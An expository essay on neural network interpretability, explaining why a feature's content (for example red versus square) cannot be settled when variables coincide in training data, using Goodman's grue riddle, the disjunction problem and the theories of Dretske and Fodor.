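# What a neural network feature represents when several variables coincide on the training data

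## What it means to say that a feature represents a variable

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that works in layers. An image or a sentence enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and produces a new list. The last list is the output, such as a score for each category in an image classifier, and the lists in between are the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a recursion, with a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input x and a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each later layer l. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total, so the activations at any depth are the encoded input plus the results of all earlier layers.

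During training, an algorithm runs the network on many examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. No engineer decides what a given intermediate number should stand for, so interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards.

Interpretability researchers usually analyze a network in terms of features, each of which they treat as one unit of meaning. A feature can be a neuron (a single position in a list of activations), a direction in the space of activations (a weighted combination of neurons), or an element of a dictionary that a second model has learned from the activations. Researchers look beyond single neurons because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain that this happens because a network can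 store more properties than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, although the overlap causes some interference.

Definitions of a feature differ in how much they assume about its meaning. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace of the activations as a feature and leave it to experiments to show whether it means anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ties each feature to a concept by requiring its activation to be "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of" that concept. Its example is a neuron for "blue". The neuron's activation is high at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing it can shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. However, a neuron whose activation is close to zero on every other input researchers have tried can still respond to an input they haven't.

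### Labels

To label a feature, a researcher typically runs many inputs through the network, sorts them by how strongly the feature responds, and looks for what the top ones have in common. Increasingly, another model does this last step. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the usual procedure for language models, in which a second language model reads text that triggers the feature at various strengths and writes a short description. Grindrod also reports a case where the top activations suggested that the description was somewhat inaccurate.

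Such mistakes happen because the top inputs share many properties, and the feature may respond to only one of them. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a neuron that fires for cartons but is labeled "cat", because cats often sit in cartons, and a neuron that fires for spiderwebs but is labeled "spider". *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a language-model feature labeled "third-person singular verbs". Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fit those titles because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, even though the feature does not respond to such verbs in general.

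### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" can refer to something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, or to a property of the input, such as being red. These two uses are easy to mix up, and Iwan Williams (2024) collects examples from well-known interpretability papers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*. One paper describes features as connected by weights, which places them inside the network, but also mentions neurons that recognise "dog related features", which places them in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but they also apply it to curve detectors, which are part of the network.

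Philosophers of mind distinguish between a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, here the neuron or direction. The content is what the vehicle represents, for example "red" or "square". On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the coastline is the content. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the two. A property of the data, such as "is written in French", is a function ρᵢ that assigns each input x a value fᵢ = ρᵢ(x). The network carries that value along a direction wᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d. Each ρᵢ is a candidate content, and each wᵢ is a vehicle. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle, and a "candidate variable" is any property of inputs, or of the world behind them, that the feature might represent.

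A researcher can know a lot about a vehicle (where it is in the network, which weights feed into it, how removing it changes the output) and still be unsure of its content.

### Why representing is more than correlating

An obvious proposal is that a feature represents whatever its activation correlates with. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the least demanding of several notions of representation in current use. Under this notion, any internal state that carries information about something represents that thing, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The notion is useful in computer science, where people often want to compare the mathematical properties of activations without arguing about meaning. But it has two gaps that matter for labels.

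On the information-only notion, a feature can represent several things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of simple cells in the visual cortex, which respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, about the boundary between two objects in the world, and about a small element of visual texture, so on this notion it plausibly represents all three.

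Defining representation as carrying information also leaves no room for error. Suppose two people look at the same scene, one of them through prisms that flip the image left to right. The person with the prisms reaches left for a cup that is on the right, and the natural explanation is that their visual system has misrepresented the cup's position. Yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about the scene, because flipping an image destroys none of it, so information alone gives no grounds for calling one of them wrong.

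A feature misrepresents when it is active although what it represents is absent, and this counts as an error. The online dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies this idea to interpretability, using an old philosophical example in which someone sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. If an internal state means whatever sets it off, then this one means "horse, or cow at night", and the observer has made no mistake, because there is a cow outside at night. Philosophers call the difficulty of excluding such readings the disjunction problem. The same dialogue points out that when an image classifier calls a raccoon a cat, this may be an error only by the standard of the people who wanted a cat detector. It is harder to say whether a feature can be wrong by a standard of its own.

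According to some accounts, something counts as a representation only if it can be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for representation in language models: information, use, and misrepresentation. Requiring the possibility of error is reasonable because a label such as "red" is more informative than a list of the inputs that have activated a feature so far. The label divides all possible activations, including ones nobody has seen, into correct and incorrect.

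### Red squares and blue circles

Suppose a classifier is trained only on images of red squares, labeled 1, and blue circles, labeled 0. After training, it makes no mistakes on such images, and one of its units is active on every red square and inactive on every blue circle. It is hard to tell whether the unit represents red, square, both together, or either one.

| Input | Occurs in training | Red | Square | Red and square | Red or square |
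|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four candidates agree with the unit on every training input. They differ from one another only on the red circle and the blue square. These are crossed inputs, meaning inputs on which variables that agreed throughout training take different values. A distribution shift, which is a change in the kind of inputs a network receives, may introduce crossed inputs.

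Two variables V₁ and V₂ coincide when P(V₁ = V₂) = 1 under the training distribution. For a finite training set with equally weighted examples, this means that they have the same value on every example. Coinciding is stricter than correlating. Cats and cartons correlate, but some photographs show an empty carton, and those photographs can separate the two variables. Coinciding is also weaker than being the same variable. Red and square are different properties because a red circle is possible, even though the training distribution gives red circles a probability of zero.

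If f₁ stands for red and f₂ for square in Shi and colleagues' sum, and the two always match, then f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ = f₁(w₁ + w₂). Only the combined direction w₁ + w₂ appears on the training data, and it carries the values of red and square equally well. Barez and colleagues' definition also doesn't settle which of the two the unit represents, so long as the tests stay within the training distribution. The unit's activation predicts both red and square perfectly. If an experimenter raises the activation and the output moves towards label 1, that result fits both variables, because red things and square things all have that label.

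Showing the unit a red circle produces new evidence but doesn't by itself settle what the unit represents. Suppose the unit activates. The response is correct if the unit's content is red or red-or-square, but if its content is square, the unit has misrepresented the circle as a square. The activation fits both descriptions unless we have a way to determine which activations are errors. The training labels don't provide one, because nobody specified a label for red circles.

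Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a parallel case in which the answer matters in practice. A model translates from English into Spanish, which requires a gender for "the doctor", and one neuron causes the masculine article "el". In the toy training data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so the neuron could be identifying either. If it identifies doctors, the model is choosing a gender based on profession, which is a worrying bias, whereas identifying men would imply no bias. Lee and colleagues call the interpretation underdetermined on the training set and recommend the one that still holds on inputs outside it.

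### Whether we can find out, and whether there is anything to find

That recommendation addresses how to find out which variable the unit represents, but not whether there is a fact to find. When the available evidence fits several variables equally well, the choice between them is underdetermined, and we need better evidence. The second question is whether, before the network has seen a red circle, it is already true that the unit represents red and false that it represents square. If there is no such fact, the unit's content is indeterminate, and more evidence won't help.

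Lacking the evidence to settle a question is different from there being no fact that would settle it. Joshi and colleagues have an example of the first, although they use it for a different purpose. One of two iron filings is magnetised, and looking at them, weighing them and picking them up will not reveal which, but a magnet will. Hamlet's blood group is an example of the second. No archive will settle it, because Shakespeare did not give him one. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether the unit in the classifier represents red or square, or there may be none. Being unable to tell red from square on the training data is compatible with both.

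In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction between a theory of content and a method of ascription. A theory of content explains what makes a representation represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. A method of ascription is a procedure for working out which contents a network has. The choice of method depends partly on the theory, since a researcher who thinks content depends on causes will run different tests from one who thinks it depends on use. But even a precise method can measure something other than content.

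Identifiability is the formal study of what evidence can determine. Joshi and colleagues note that identifiability results concern what a method can recover and do not establish what exists. They consider texts in which every change of sentiment brings a change of topic. A procedure that learns from such variation will not recover sentiment and topic separately, but this alone does not show that the language model under study has no feature for sentiment.

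### The network's data and the interpreter's data

Variables can coincide in the data that trained the network, as red and square do, or in the data that a researcher later uses to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show how much a label can depend on the researcher's data. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early and widely used language model. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meanings of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they were about historical events and began with a date. In a sample from online novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

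The model stayed the same and only the study data changed. Anyone who had studied the neuron only on Quora would have given it a clear label and seen no sign that it showed other patterns elsewhere. Other neurons also showed several patterns, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four text collections. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of the 25 neuron displays they examined, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences.

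Variables can coincide in the images used to study a network or in the data used to train it, and the two cases call for different responses. Suppose a network has trained on all four combinations of two colours and two shapes, but an interpreter studies it with only red squares and blue circles. The interpreter cannot distinguish a response to red from a response to square, but the training data did separate them, and testing the other two combinations will show how the unit responds to each. Now suppose the network has trained on only red squares and blue circles, and the interpreter has images of all four combinations. The interpreter can observe how the unit responds to each one, but no number of new images will change the fact that colour and shape always coincided during training.

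Better labelling methods have the same limits. Bouanani and colleagues pair each strongly activating image with the most similar image in the study set whose activation is below the neuron's average. A captioning model then describes what the first group has and the second lacks. This works well for the carton neuron if the study set contains cats without cartons. But if the set contains only red squares and blue circles, every red square is paired with a blue circle, which lacks both redness and squareness, so the captioning model has no basis for choosing between the two properties.

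## Why the training data cannot decide between coinciding variables

The loss is the error that training reduces. For one input x it is ℓ(f(x), y(x)), where f(x) is the network's output and y(x) is the desired output. The expected loss is the average over the training distribution, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

L(f) = Σₓ P(x) · ℓ(f(x), y(x))

An input that never occurs has P(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum, whatever the network outputs for it. So if two functions f and g give the same output on every input that does occur, L(f) = L(g). In the classifier for red squares and blue circles, a function that outputs 1 for anything red has the same loss as a function that outputs 1 for anything square, for any choice of ℓ.

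The argument also covers a unit inside the network, even though the loss depends only on the final output. We can write the output as F(a(x), r(x)), where a(x) is the unit's activation and r(x) is everything else that the later layers use. If we replace a with another function that has the same values on all the training inputs, the later layers receive the same numbers, so the outputs on those inputs and the loss stay the same. If red and square coincide on the training data, swapping a unit that computes red for one that computes square would therefore not change the loss.

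Economists know this problem from regression. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, considers predicting y from x at a value x₀ outside the range the sampling process can produce. We can learn the joint distribution of x and y from the observations, but that distribution is the same however y behaves at x₀. Tests on such data can therefore detect a model's errors within the observed range, but not at x₀.

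Manski also discusses the case where one explanatory variable is a function of another. Finding out what colour contributes when shape is held fixed would require comparing a red square with a blue square, but the training data contain no blue squares. Sometimes an assumption about how the output depends on the variables makes it possible to separate their contributions. For example, if the output is a weighted sum of v and v², observations at several values of v can determine both weights. But red and square always have the same value in the training data, so even if the output is a weighted sum of the two, the data determine only the sum of their weights.

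Developers usually hold out part of the data to test the finished model, but it comes from the same distribution and contains no red circles either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on such held-out data. Its examples, in fields including medical imaging and genomics, show that these models can behave very differently once in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) attributes this to the loss, which training estimates only on inputs from the training distribution and which therefore does not determine performance on other inputs.

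Functions with equal loss can differ in how likely training is to produce them, because learners have inductive biases. Two training runs on the same data can also end with different functions. But the data fit red and square equally well, so whatever favours one over the other comes from the learner or from chance.

### Counting the functions that fit

The training data for the classifier fill two cells of a two-by-two table.

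| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| **Red** | seen, output 1 | never seen |
| **Blue** | never seen | seen, output 0 |

A Boolean function of colour and shape puts a 0 or a 1 in each of the four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. The data fix two cells and leave two free, so 2² = 4 functions fit. These are the four candidates already listed for the unit: V₁ (red), V₂ (square), V₁ AND V₂, and V₁ OR V₂. The data rule out the other twelve, including "blue", "circle" and the two functions that give every input the same output.

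Suppose that size coincides with colour and shape as well, so that training contains only large red squares and small blue circles. There are now eight combinations, of which six never occur, and 2⁶ = 64 functions fit. In general, k coinciding binary variables have 2ᵏ combinations, of which training contains two, and the number of functions that fit is

2^(2ᵏ − 2)

The number of functions that fit the training data is 64 for k = 3, 16,384 for k = 4 and more than a billion for k = 5. When k = 2, all the functions that fit have short names. But many of the 64 for k = 3 would never occur to anyone writing a label. One example is active on squares that are either large and red or small and blue.

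For any unseen combination, exactly half of the fitting functions output 1. Reversing a fitting function's output on that combination alone gives another function that fits, so the fitting functions come in pairs that disagree there. Vidal's lecture slide *Unbiased Learner* states that a learner that allows every possible function cannot generalise beyond the examples it has seen, and would need every example to learn the concept. In the two-by-two case, a red circle labelled 1 would leave "red" and "red or square", and a blue square labelled 0 would then leave only "red". With ten coinciding variables, identifying the function would require labels for all 1,022 missing combinations.

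Even these counts are too low for a real network, because they cover only yes-or-no functions of variables that someone has already named. Images have countless other properties, and activations vary by degree. Scorzato (2025) makes the general point in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that infinitely many models fit any amount of data.

### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known statement of the problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. In the chapter *The New Riddle of Induction*, he observes that finding one piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that other pieces do too, but finding one man in a room who is a third son doesn't support the claim that the other men in the room are third sons. Goodman calls the copper hypothesis lawlike and the third-son hypothesis accidental, and he looks for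 a rule to tell the two types apart.

To show how hard this is, Goodman invents a predicate. A thing is grue if someone examines it before some fixed time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. If all the emeralds examined before t are green, they are also all grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis implies that an emerald first examined after t is green, and the second implies that it is blue. No emerald has to change colour, since a grue emerald first examined after t can have been blue all along.

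The same method works for other predictions. Goodman defines an "emerose" as an emerald examined before t or a rose examined later. Every emerose examined so far is grue, which by the same reasoning supports the prediction that roses examined later will be blue. Goodman held that a suitable predicate could support any prediction, but he only illustrated this with examples. Becker (1977) gave the general argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*.

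Which predicate looks artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts with. "Grue" can look artificial to us because we define it using "green", "blue" and a time t. Goodman introduces a companion predicate, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", so for that speaker the definition of "green" would mention a time.

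This matters for labels because a network doesn't start with English words. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle to features that help networks classify images but people find incomprehensible. It suggests that people find green things similar because recognising them was useful to our ancestors. A list of candidate labels using only familiar English words may therefore leave out the variable a feature follows.

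The table for red and square also fits green and grue if we add some sapphires to Goodman's example, which has only green emeralds. People examined the sapphires before t and found them to be blue, so they are neither green nor grue.

| | Grue | Not grue |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | green stones examined before t (seen) | green stones not examined before t (unseen) |
| **Blue** | blue stones not examined before t (unseen) | blue stones examined before t (seen) |

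Green corresponds to red, and grue corresponds to square. A green stone first observed after t corresponds to a red circle, and a blue one corresponds to a blue square.

*Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (Deng and Varzi, 2019) applies Goodman's riddle to machine learning and concludes that the data and the hypotheses alone do not require anyone to prefer "green". Philosophers have proposed entrenchment (how often people have used a predicate in past predictions), simplicity and naturalness as tie-breakers, but all three go beyond the evidence from the examined emeralds. Scorzato reports that no solution has gained wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman's book.

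Goodman asks which hypothesis we should project, that is, extend from the cases we have examined to the rest. A gemmologist at time t still has to choose one. A trained network, by contrast, already extends one hypothesis to new cases, because its weights fix an output for every possible input, including red circles. The interpreter wants to know which hypothesis that is, whether or not it is sensible. Even a complete solution to Goodman's riddle might not help, since colour could be the right variable to project while the unit follows shape.

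The equal-loss argument shows that the match between outputs and labels on the training data isn't enough to make the unit's content red rather than square. It doesn't show that the content is indeterminate, because the finished weights also reflect the network's design, its starting weights and the order of the examples, and these might make a difference. But even if these factors determine the unit's activation on a red circle, they may not settle whether that activation is correct or an error. Saul Kripke raised a similar doubt about people, using "quus", an invented operation that agrees with addition on every sum a person has done so far.

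### Which coincidences a shift can break

Whether crossed inputs will ever turn up depends on why the variables coincide. Sometimes they coincide by an accident of sampling, as when the world contains plenty of red circles but the classifier's training set happens to have none. Deng and Varzi describe a real case close to this, in which a classifier appeared to identify criminals from their portraits. A rebuttal found that it was relying on whether people frowned. Criminals can smile and other people can frown, so a different set of photographs would separate the two variables.

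Other coincidences come from a regularity in the environment. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) notes that shape, texture and colour are often correlated in natural objects. Lighting can produce a stricter coincidence. When light falls on a wall from above, a bump is brighter on its upper side and a dent is brighter on its lower side. If a network trains only on photographs of bumps and dents lit this way, "bulges outward" and "is brighter at the top" coincide. They would no longer coincide if the light came from a lamp on the floor, because bumps would then be brighter at the bottom.

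A regularity of this sort, unlike an accidental one, gives a reason to expect the next case to be like the previous ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains that lawlike statements support claims about what would happen in other circumstances. If the thing in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity, but bringing another man into a room of third sons wouldn't make him a third son. Similarly, a new bump under the same light would be brighter at the top. This expectation holds only while the light comes from above, which a distribution shift can change.

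Some regularities follow from laws of nature and hold in every real scene. A shift in a network's inputs might still break them, because the inputs are lists of numbers that need not come from a camera. For example, an opaque ball held above the ground in sunlight casts a shadow, but an animator can leave the shadow out.

Finally, two variables can coincide by necessity. A closed figure with straight sides has three corners if and only if it has three sides. No data can contain such a figure with only one of these properties, so no distribution shift could separate them. Rubbing out the corners of a drawn triangle might affect a unit that counts corners differently from one that counts sides, but the drawing would no longer show a closed figure.

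Philosophers disagree about whether properties that necessarily coincide are distinct. On the modal theory, properties that necessarily apply to the same things are the same property, so asking whether a unit represents "triangular" or "three-sided" would be asking about one property under two names. Elliott Sober argued against this theory by describing a machine whose output depends on whether a figure is a triangle and not on whether it is three-sided. Marshall (2022) replies in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory* that the argument fails. *Information and Content*, by contrast, requires any theory of content to be able to distinguish even necessarily equivalent contents. If that requirement is right, the difference between such contents must come from something other than which inputs have the property.

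### Why more data of the same kind does not help

A larger sample helps when two variables match only by chance. If a fraction p of the source's inputs are crossed, the chance that n independent examples include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 examples and less than 1 in 20,000 for 1,000 examples. But if the source never produces crossed inputs, p = 0 and the chance is 1 for every n, so even ten million more red squares and blue circles would leave four functions that fit.

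Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes problems of statistical imprecision, which shrink as the sample grows, from problems of identification, which remain even in an unlimited sample. Missing data can cause an identification problem. If some people don't answer a survey, asking more people brings in more answers but also more gaps, and we can't work out the exact average without knowing why people don't answer. Better data helps, which for the classifier means labelled examples from the two empty cells.

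Goodman's criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap shows that a single example can separate coinciding variables. Carnap wanted to recover qualities such as colours using only a record of which experiences resemble one another in some respect. His method groups experiences that all resemble each other, making each group as large as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with six striped patches. When every patch containing green also contains black, the method finds groups for black and red but none for green, because the green patches are all in the larger black group. Goodman called this the difficulty of constant companionship. It arises even though black also occurs without green, so green and black are less closely linked than red and square. Replacing one of the green-and-black patches with a plain green one lets the method find green.

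When better data are unavailable, Manski recommends reporting every hypothesis that fits the data instead of picking one. For the unit in the classifier, these are the four candidates, if we consider only colour and shape. Listing all four expresses uncertainty about what the unit represents. Saying that the unit represents "red or square" is a different claim, because it picks one of the four.

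## What makes the feature active, and the disjunction problem

The training labels leave four candidates for what the classifier's unit represents. Perhaps the unit represents whatever in each red square makes it active. The simplest version of this idea is the crude causal theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) formulates it, a representation R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R.

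What caused a picture can sometimes settle what it represents when its appearance can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The picture looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. Red and square are harder to separate in this way because they are properties of one object. The same red square was present whichever property made the unit active.

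### The horse and the cow at night

The crude causal theory leaves no room for error. When someone takes a cow for a horse at night, the cow causes an internal state, H. Under the theory, H therefore means "horse or cow at night", so the observer is right. Every later mistake expands the content in the same way. If a large dog in fog causes H next week, H will also mean large dogs in fog.

One reply is that only reliable causes count, and cows rarely cause H. The chapter *Covariance II* answers that we can make any cause reliable by describing its circumstances in enough detail, since this cow, in this light and from this angle, would cause H every time. Some mistakes are also systematic. If a person always takes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause that person's "mouse" state, but we still want to call it a mistake.

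Another reply is that only causes under good viewing conditions determine what H means. This would exclude the cow at night, but we would still need to explain why H should keep the same meaning in poor light. The reply doesn't help with the classifier, because a red square in perfect light is still both red and square.

The online dialogue that applies the cow example to interpretability describes a hypothetical network that removes noise from images and has a direction for horses. When the network receives a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse direction becomes active and the network outputs a picture of a horse. A researcher looking for a direction that is active if and only if the picture contains a horse would reject this one because of the cow. Another researcher might keep it and label it "horses and dark cows". If the direction does represent horses, both researchers have mistaken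 an error for part of its meaning.

This kind of error is easy to confuse with polysemanticity. Suppose a unit is active for both horses and submarines, and later layers combine it with other units that differ between the two, so the network classifies both correctly. The unit has two uses, and its activation for a submarine is not an error. In the denoising network, however, the later layers produce a horse where there was a cow. A list of activating inputs looks much the same in both cases (horses and something else), because the difference is in how later layers use the activation.

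A state can also occur when what it represents is absent, without any error. The question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may make someone think of dogs when no dog is around. Boghossian makes a similar point in *Naturalizing Content* about how thinking of horses can lead someone to think of cows. A language model's feature for dogs might likewise become active at the name "Fido". So a theory of content has to do more than separate normal causes from mistakes, since some causes are neither the thing represented nor something mistaken for it.

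### Why a correlational score cannot choose

Researchers often measure how closely an activation follows a variable. One common measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an activation A and a variable V, both with discrete values, it is

I(A; V) = Σ P(a, v) · log₂ [P(a, v) / (P(a) · P(v))]

where the sum covers every pair of values a and v. The formula uses only probabilities, including the joint probability of each pair. If V₁ and V₂ have the same value on every input, then P(A = a, V₁ = v) = P(A = a, V₂ = v) for all a and v. Every term in the two sums is therefore the same, and I(A; V₁) = I(A; V₂).

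Suppose half the classifier's training images are red squares and half are blue circles, and the unit is active (A = 1) on exactly the red squares. Then the unit is active and the image is red with probability ½, and the unit is inactive and the image is not red with probability ½. Each case adds ½ · log₂(½ / (½ · ½)) = ½, so the unit carries 1 bit of information about red. The same calculation gives 1 bit each for square, "red and square" and "red or square". These are all the same bit, because a training image's colour determines its shape.

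An imperfect unit has the same problem. A unit that is active on 90% of the red squares and 10% of the blue circles carries about 0.53 bits about each of the four candidates. Its correlation coefficients with the four candidates are equal for the same reason. Probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train to read a variable from activations, can't distinguish the candidates either. A probe for red and a probe for square would have the same activations as inputs and the same target values, so they would be the same probe.

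In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the disjunction problem to kernel alignment, a popular way of comparing whole networks. Kernel alignment measures whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Some researchers have found that alignment increases as models grow, and have suggested that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Landau and Keren reply that such measures do not determine what any internal state represents. For example, if one classifier has a unit for colour and another has a unit for shape, both units sort the red squares and blue circles into the same two groups, so the alignment between them is perfect.

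Crossed inputs break the tie between scores, but they bring back the disjunction problem. Suppose a researcher tests the unit on equal numbers of red squares, blue circles, red circles and blue squares, and finds that it is active on everything except the blue circles. Its activation carries 0.81 bits about "red or square" and only 0.31 bits about "red", so the score favours the disjunction. But the unit might represent red and respond to blue squares by mistake, and the score doesn't count those activations as errors. A description that lists exactly the inputs that activate the unit always gets the maximum score, because no variable can share more information with an activation than the activation itself contains.

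### Dretske's learning period

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from a stricter notion of information. A signal carries the information that something is F only if the probability that it is F, given the signal, is 1 because of a law and not by accident. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading would be the same if the other room were cold. Likewise, if all the spheres nearby happen to be plastic, a state can carry the information that something is spherical but not that it is plastic.

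This already goes further than mutual information. If red and square coincide only because of how someone collected the images, the unit may carry information about one and not the other, depending on how it would respond to a red circle or a blue square. But if a law connects two properties, as when light from above makes every bump brighter at the top, a signal that carries information about one may also carry information about the other.

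Information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, so he explains error through learning. A child sees birds and other things, and is corrected, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered that structure. The structure still means "bird" because it developed to carry information about birds, so the child has made a mistake.

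In a network, the learning period is the training run. By the end of the classifier's training, an active unit guarantees that the image is red, that it is square, that it is both, and that it is at least one of the two. If the unit's content is whatever it came to indicate during training, then training doesn't determine which of these four is the content.

Dretske considers a similar case. All the water a child sees while learning the word "water" contains oxygen atoms, so Dretske asks why the child's concept doesn't mean "contains oxygen". Dretske replies that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water. The child won't respond to them, which shows that the child never became sensitive to oxygen. The equivalent test for the classifier is a red circle. However, this test relies on how the trained system responds rather than on what happened during learning.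 It also threatens the account of error. If a response to rust would have shown that the concept covers more than water, a response to an airplane should show that the concept covers more than birds. Dretske needs some way to decide which responses reveal the content and which are mistakes.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, presses this point by asking what would have happened during learning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a student learns to apply a mental symbol to dogs, finishes training and then sees a fox, which triggers the symbol. If the student had seen that fox just before training ended, it would have triggered the symbol then too. So we could equally say that the student learned "dog or fox" and is now applying it correctly. Dretske can't reply that the teacher would have corrected the student, because that makes the content depend on what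 the teacher meant to teach, and he wanted to explain content without assuming that anyone already means anything.

The objection is even clearer for a network. In a simple classifier, the unit's activation depends only on the image and the weights. If the weights stay the same after training, the unit responds to a red circle exactly as it would have at the end of training. So if the response is an error now, the unit would have given the same response when its content was supposedly being fixed.

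A defender of Dretske might ask instead what would have happened if the training data had included red circles. But those images would have needed labels, and the label would have determined which candidates still fit. Nobody chose a label, so the answer depends on what the developers would have wanted, just as the student's content depended on the teacher.

Fodor also objects that there is no clear moment when a person stops learning, and the chapter after *Covariance II* adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Neither objection applies to the classifier, because its training has a definite end, and by then the unit is a perfect indicator on the training images. Yet even in a case this favourable to Dretske, the learning period doesn't determine whether the unit represents red or square. In 1986 Dretske proposed instead that a state represents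 what it has the function of indicating.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, is that errors depend on correct uses but not the other way round. Cows cause the state that means "horse" only because horses cause it and cows can look like horses. If horses stopped causing the state, cows would stop too. But if the observer learned to recognise cows at night, cows would stop causing the state and horses would still cause it. This solution does not need a special period in which errors are absent.

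More exactly, a state S means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause S;
2. anything else that causes S does so only because Xs do, and the reverse is not true;
3. this dependence holds at a single time, whatever the order in which the connections arose.

The third condition deals with cases such as Pavlov's dog. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation doesn't mean "food". Applied to networks, the condition implies that only the trained network's connections count, not the order in which training built them.

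Suppose only a colour pathway feeds the classifier's unit. The red squares in the training data activate the unit because they are red. If we cut the colour connection, they stop activating it. If we instead paint the squares blue, they also stop activating it, but other red things still do. The squares' effect on the unit depends on that of red things, but not the reverse, so the theory favours red over square, even if the network has never received a red circle.

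But it is less clear that the content is the colour of an object. An image reaches the network as pixel values, so red surfaces affect the unit only by producing high red values. A white circle under a red lamp produces them too. High red values would still activate the unit if we changed how red surfaces look, but red surfaces would not activate it if high red values no longer did. The more fundamental connection therefore seems to be with the pixel values, and the unit's response to the white circle is not an error. As Boghossian reports, Fodor's answer for a concept such as cow is that almost any glimpse or smell can prompt it, given suitable background beliefs, so no definite list of sensory inputs could be its content. That answer doesn't work for a unit with one fixed route from pixels to activation.

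Direct interventions cause a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an objection by Adams and Aizawa that microelectrodes could trigger almost any brain state without relying on its usual causes. Interpretability researchers do the equivalent whenever they set a unit's activation directly. The unit's response to these interventions doesn't depend on its response to red things, so the second condition fails. Fodor could exclude the interventions by counting only causes that act through the network's input, but this needs an extra condition.

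Now suppose that separate colour and shape pathways feed the unit, and that a signal from either is enough to activate it. On the training images it behaves exactly like the colour unit. The table gives its response to other inputs, before and after someone cuts a connection.

| Connection cut | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | active | active | active | inactive |
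| Colour | active | inactive | active | inactive |
| Shape | active | active | inactive | inactive |

Squares can still activate the unit after the colour connection is cut, and red things can still activate it after the shape connection is cut. Neither ability depends on the other, so both red and square fail the second condition. If the unit needed signals from both pathways, cutting either would stop it from activating. Each pathway's effect would then depend on the other, so red and square would still fail the condition.

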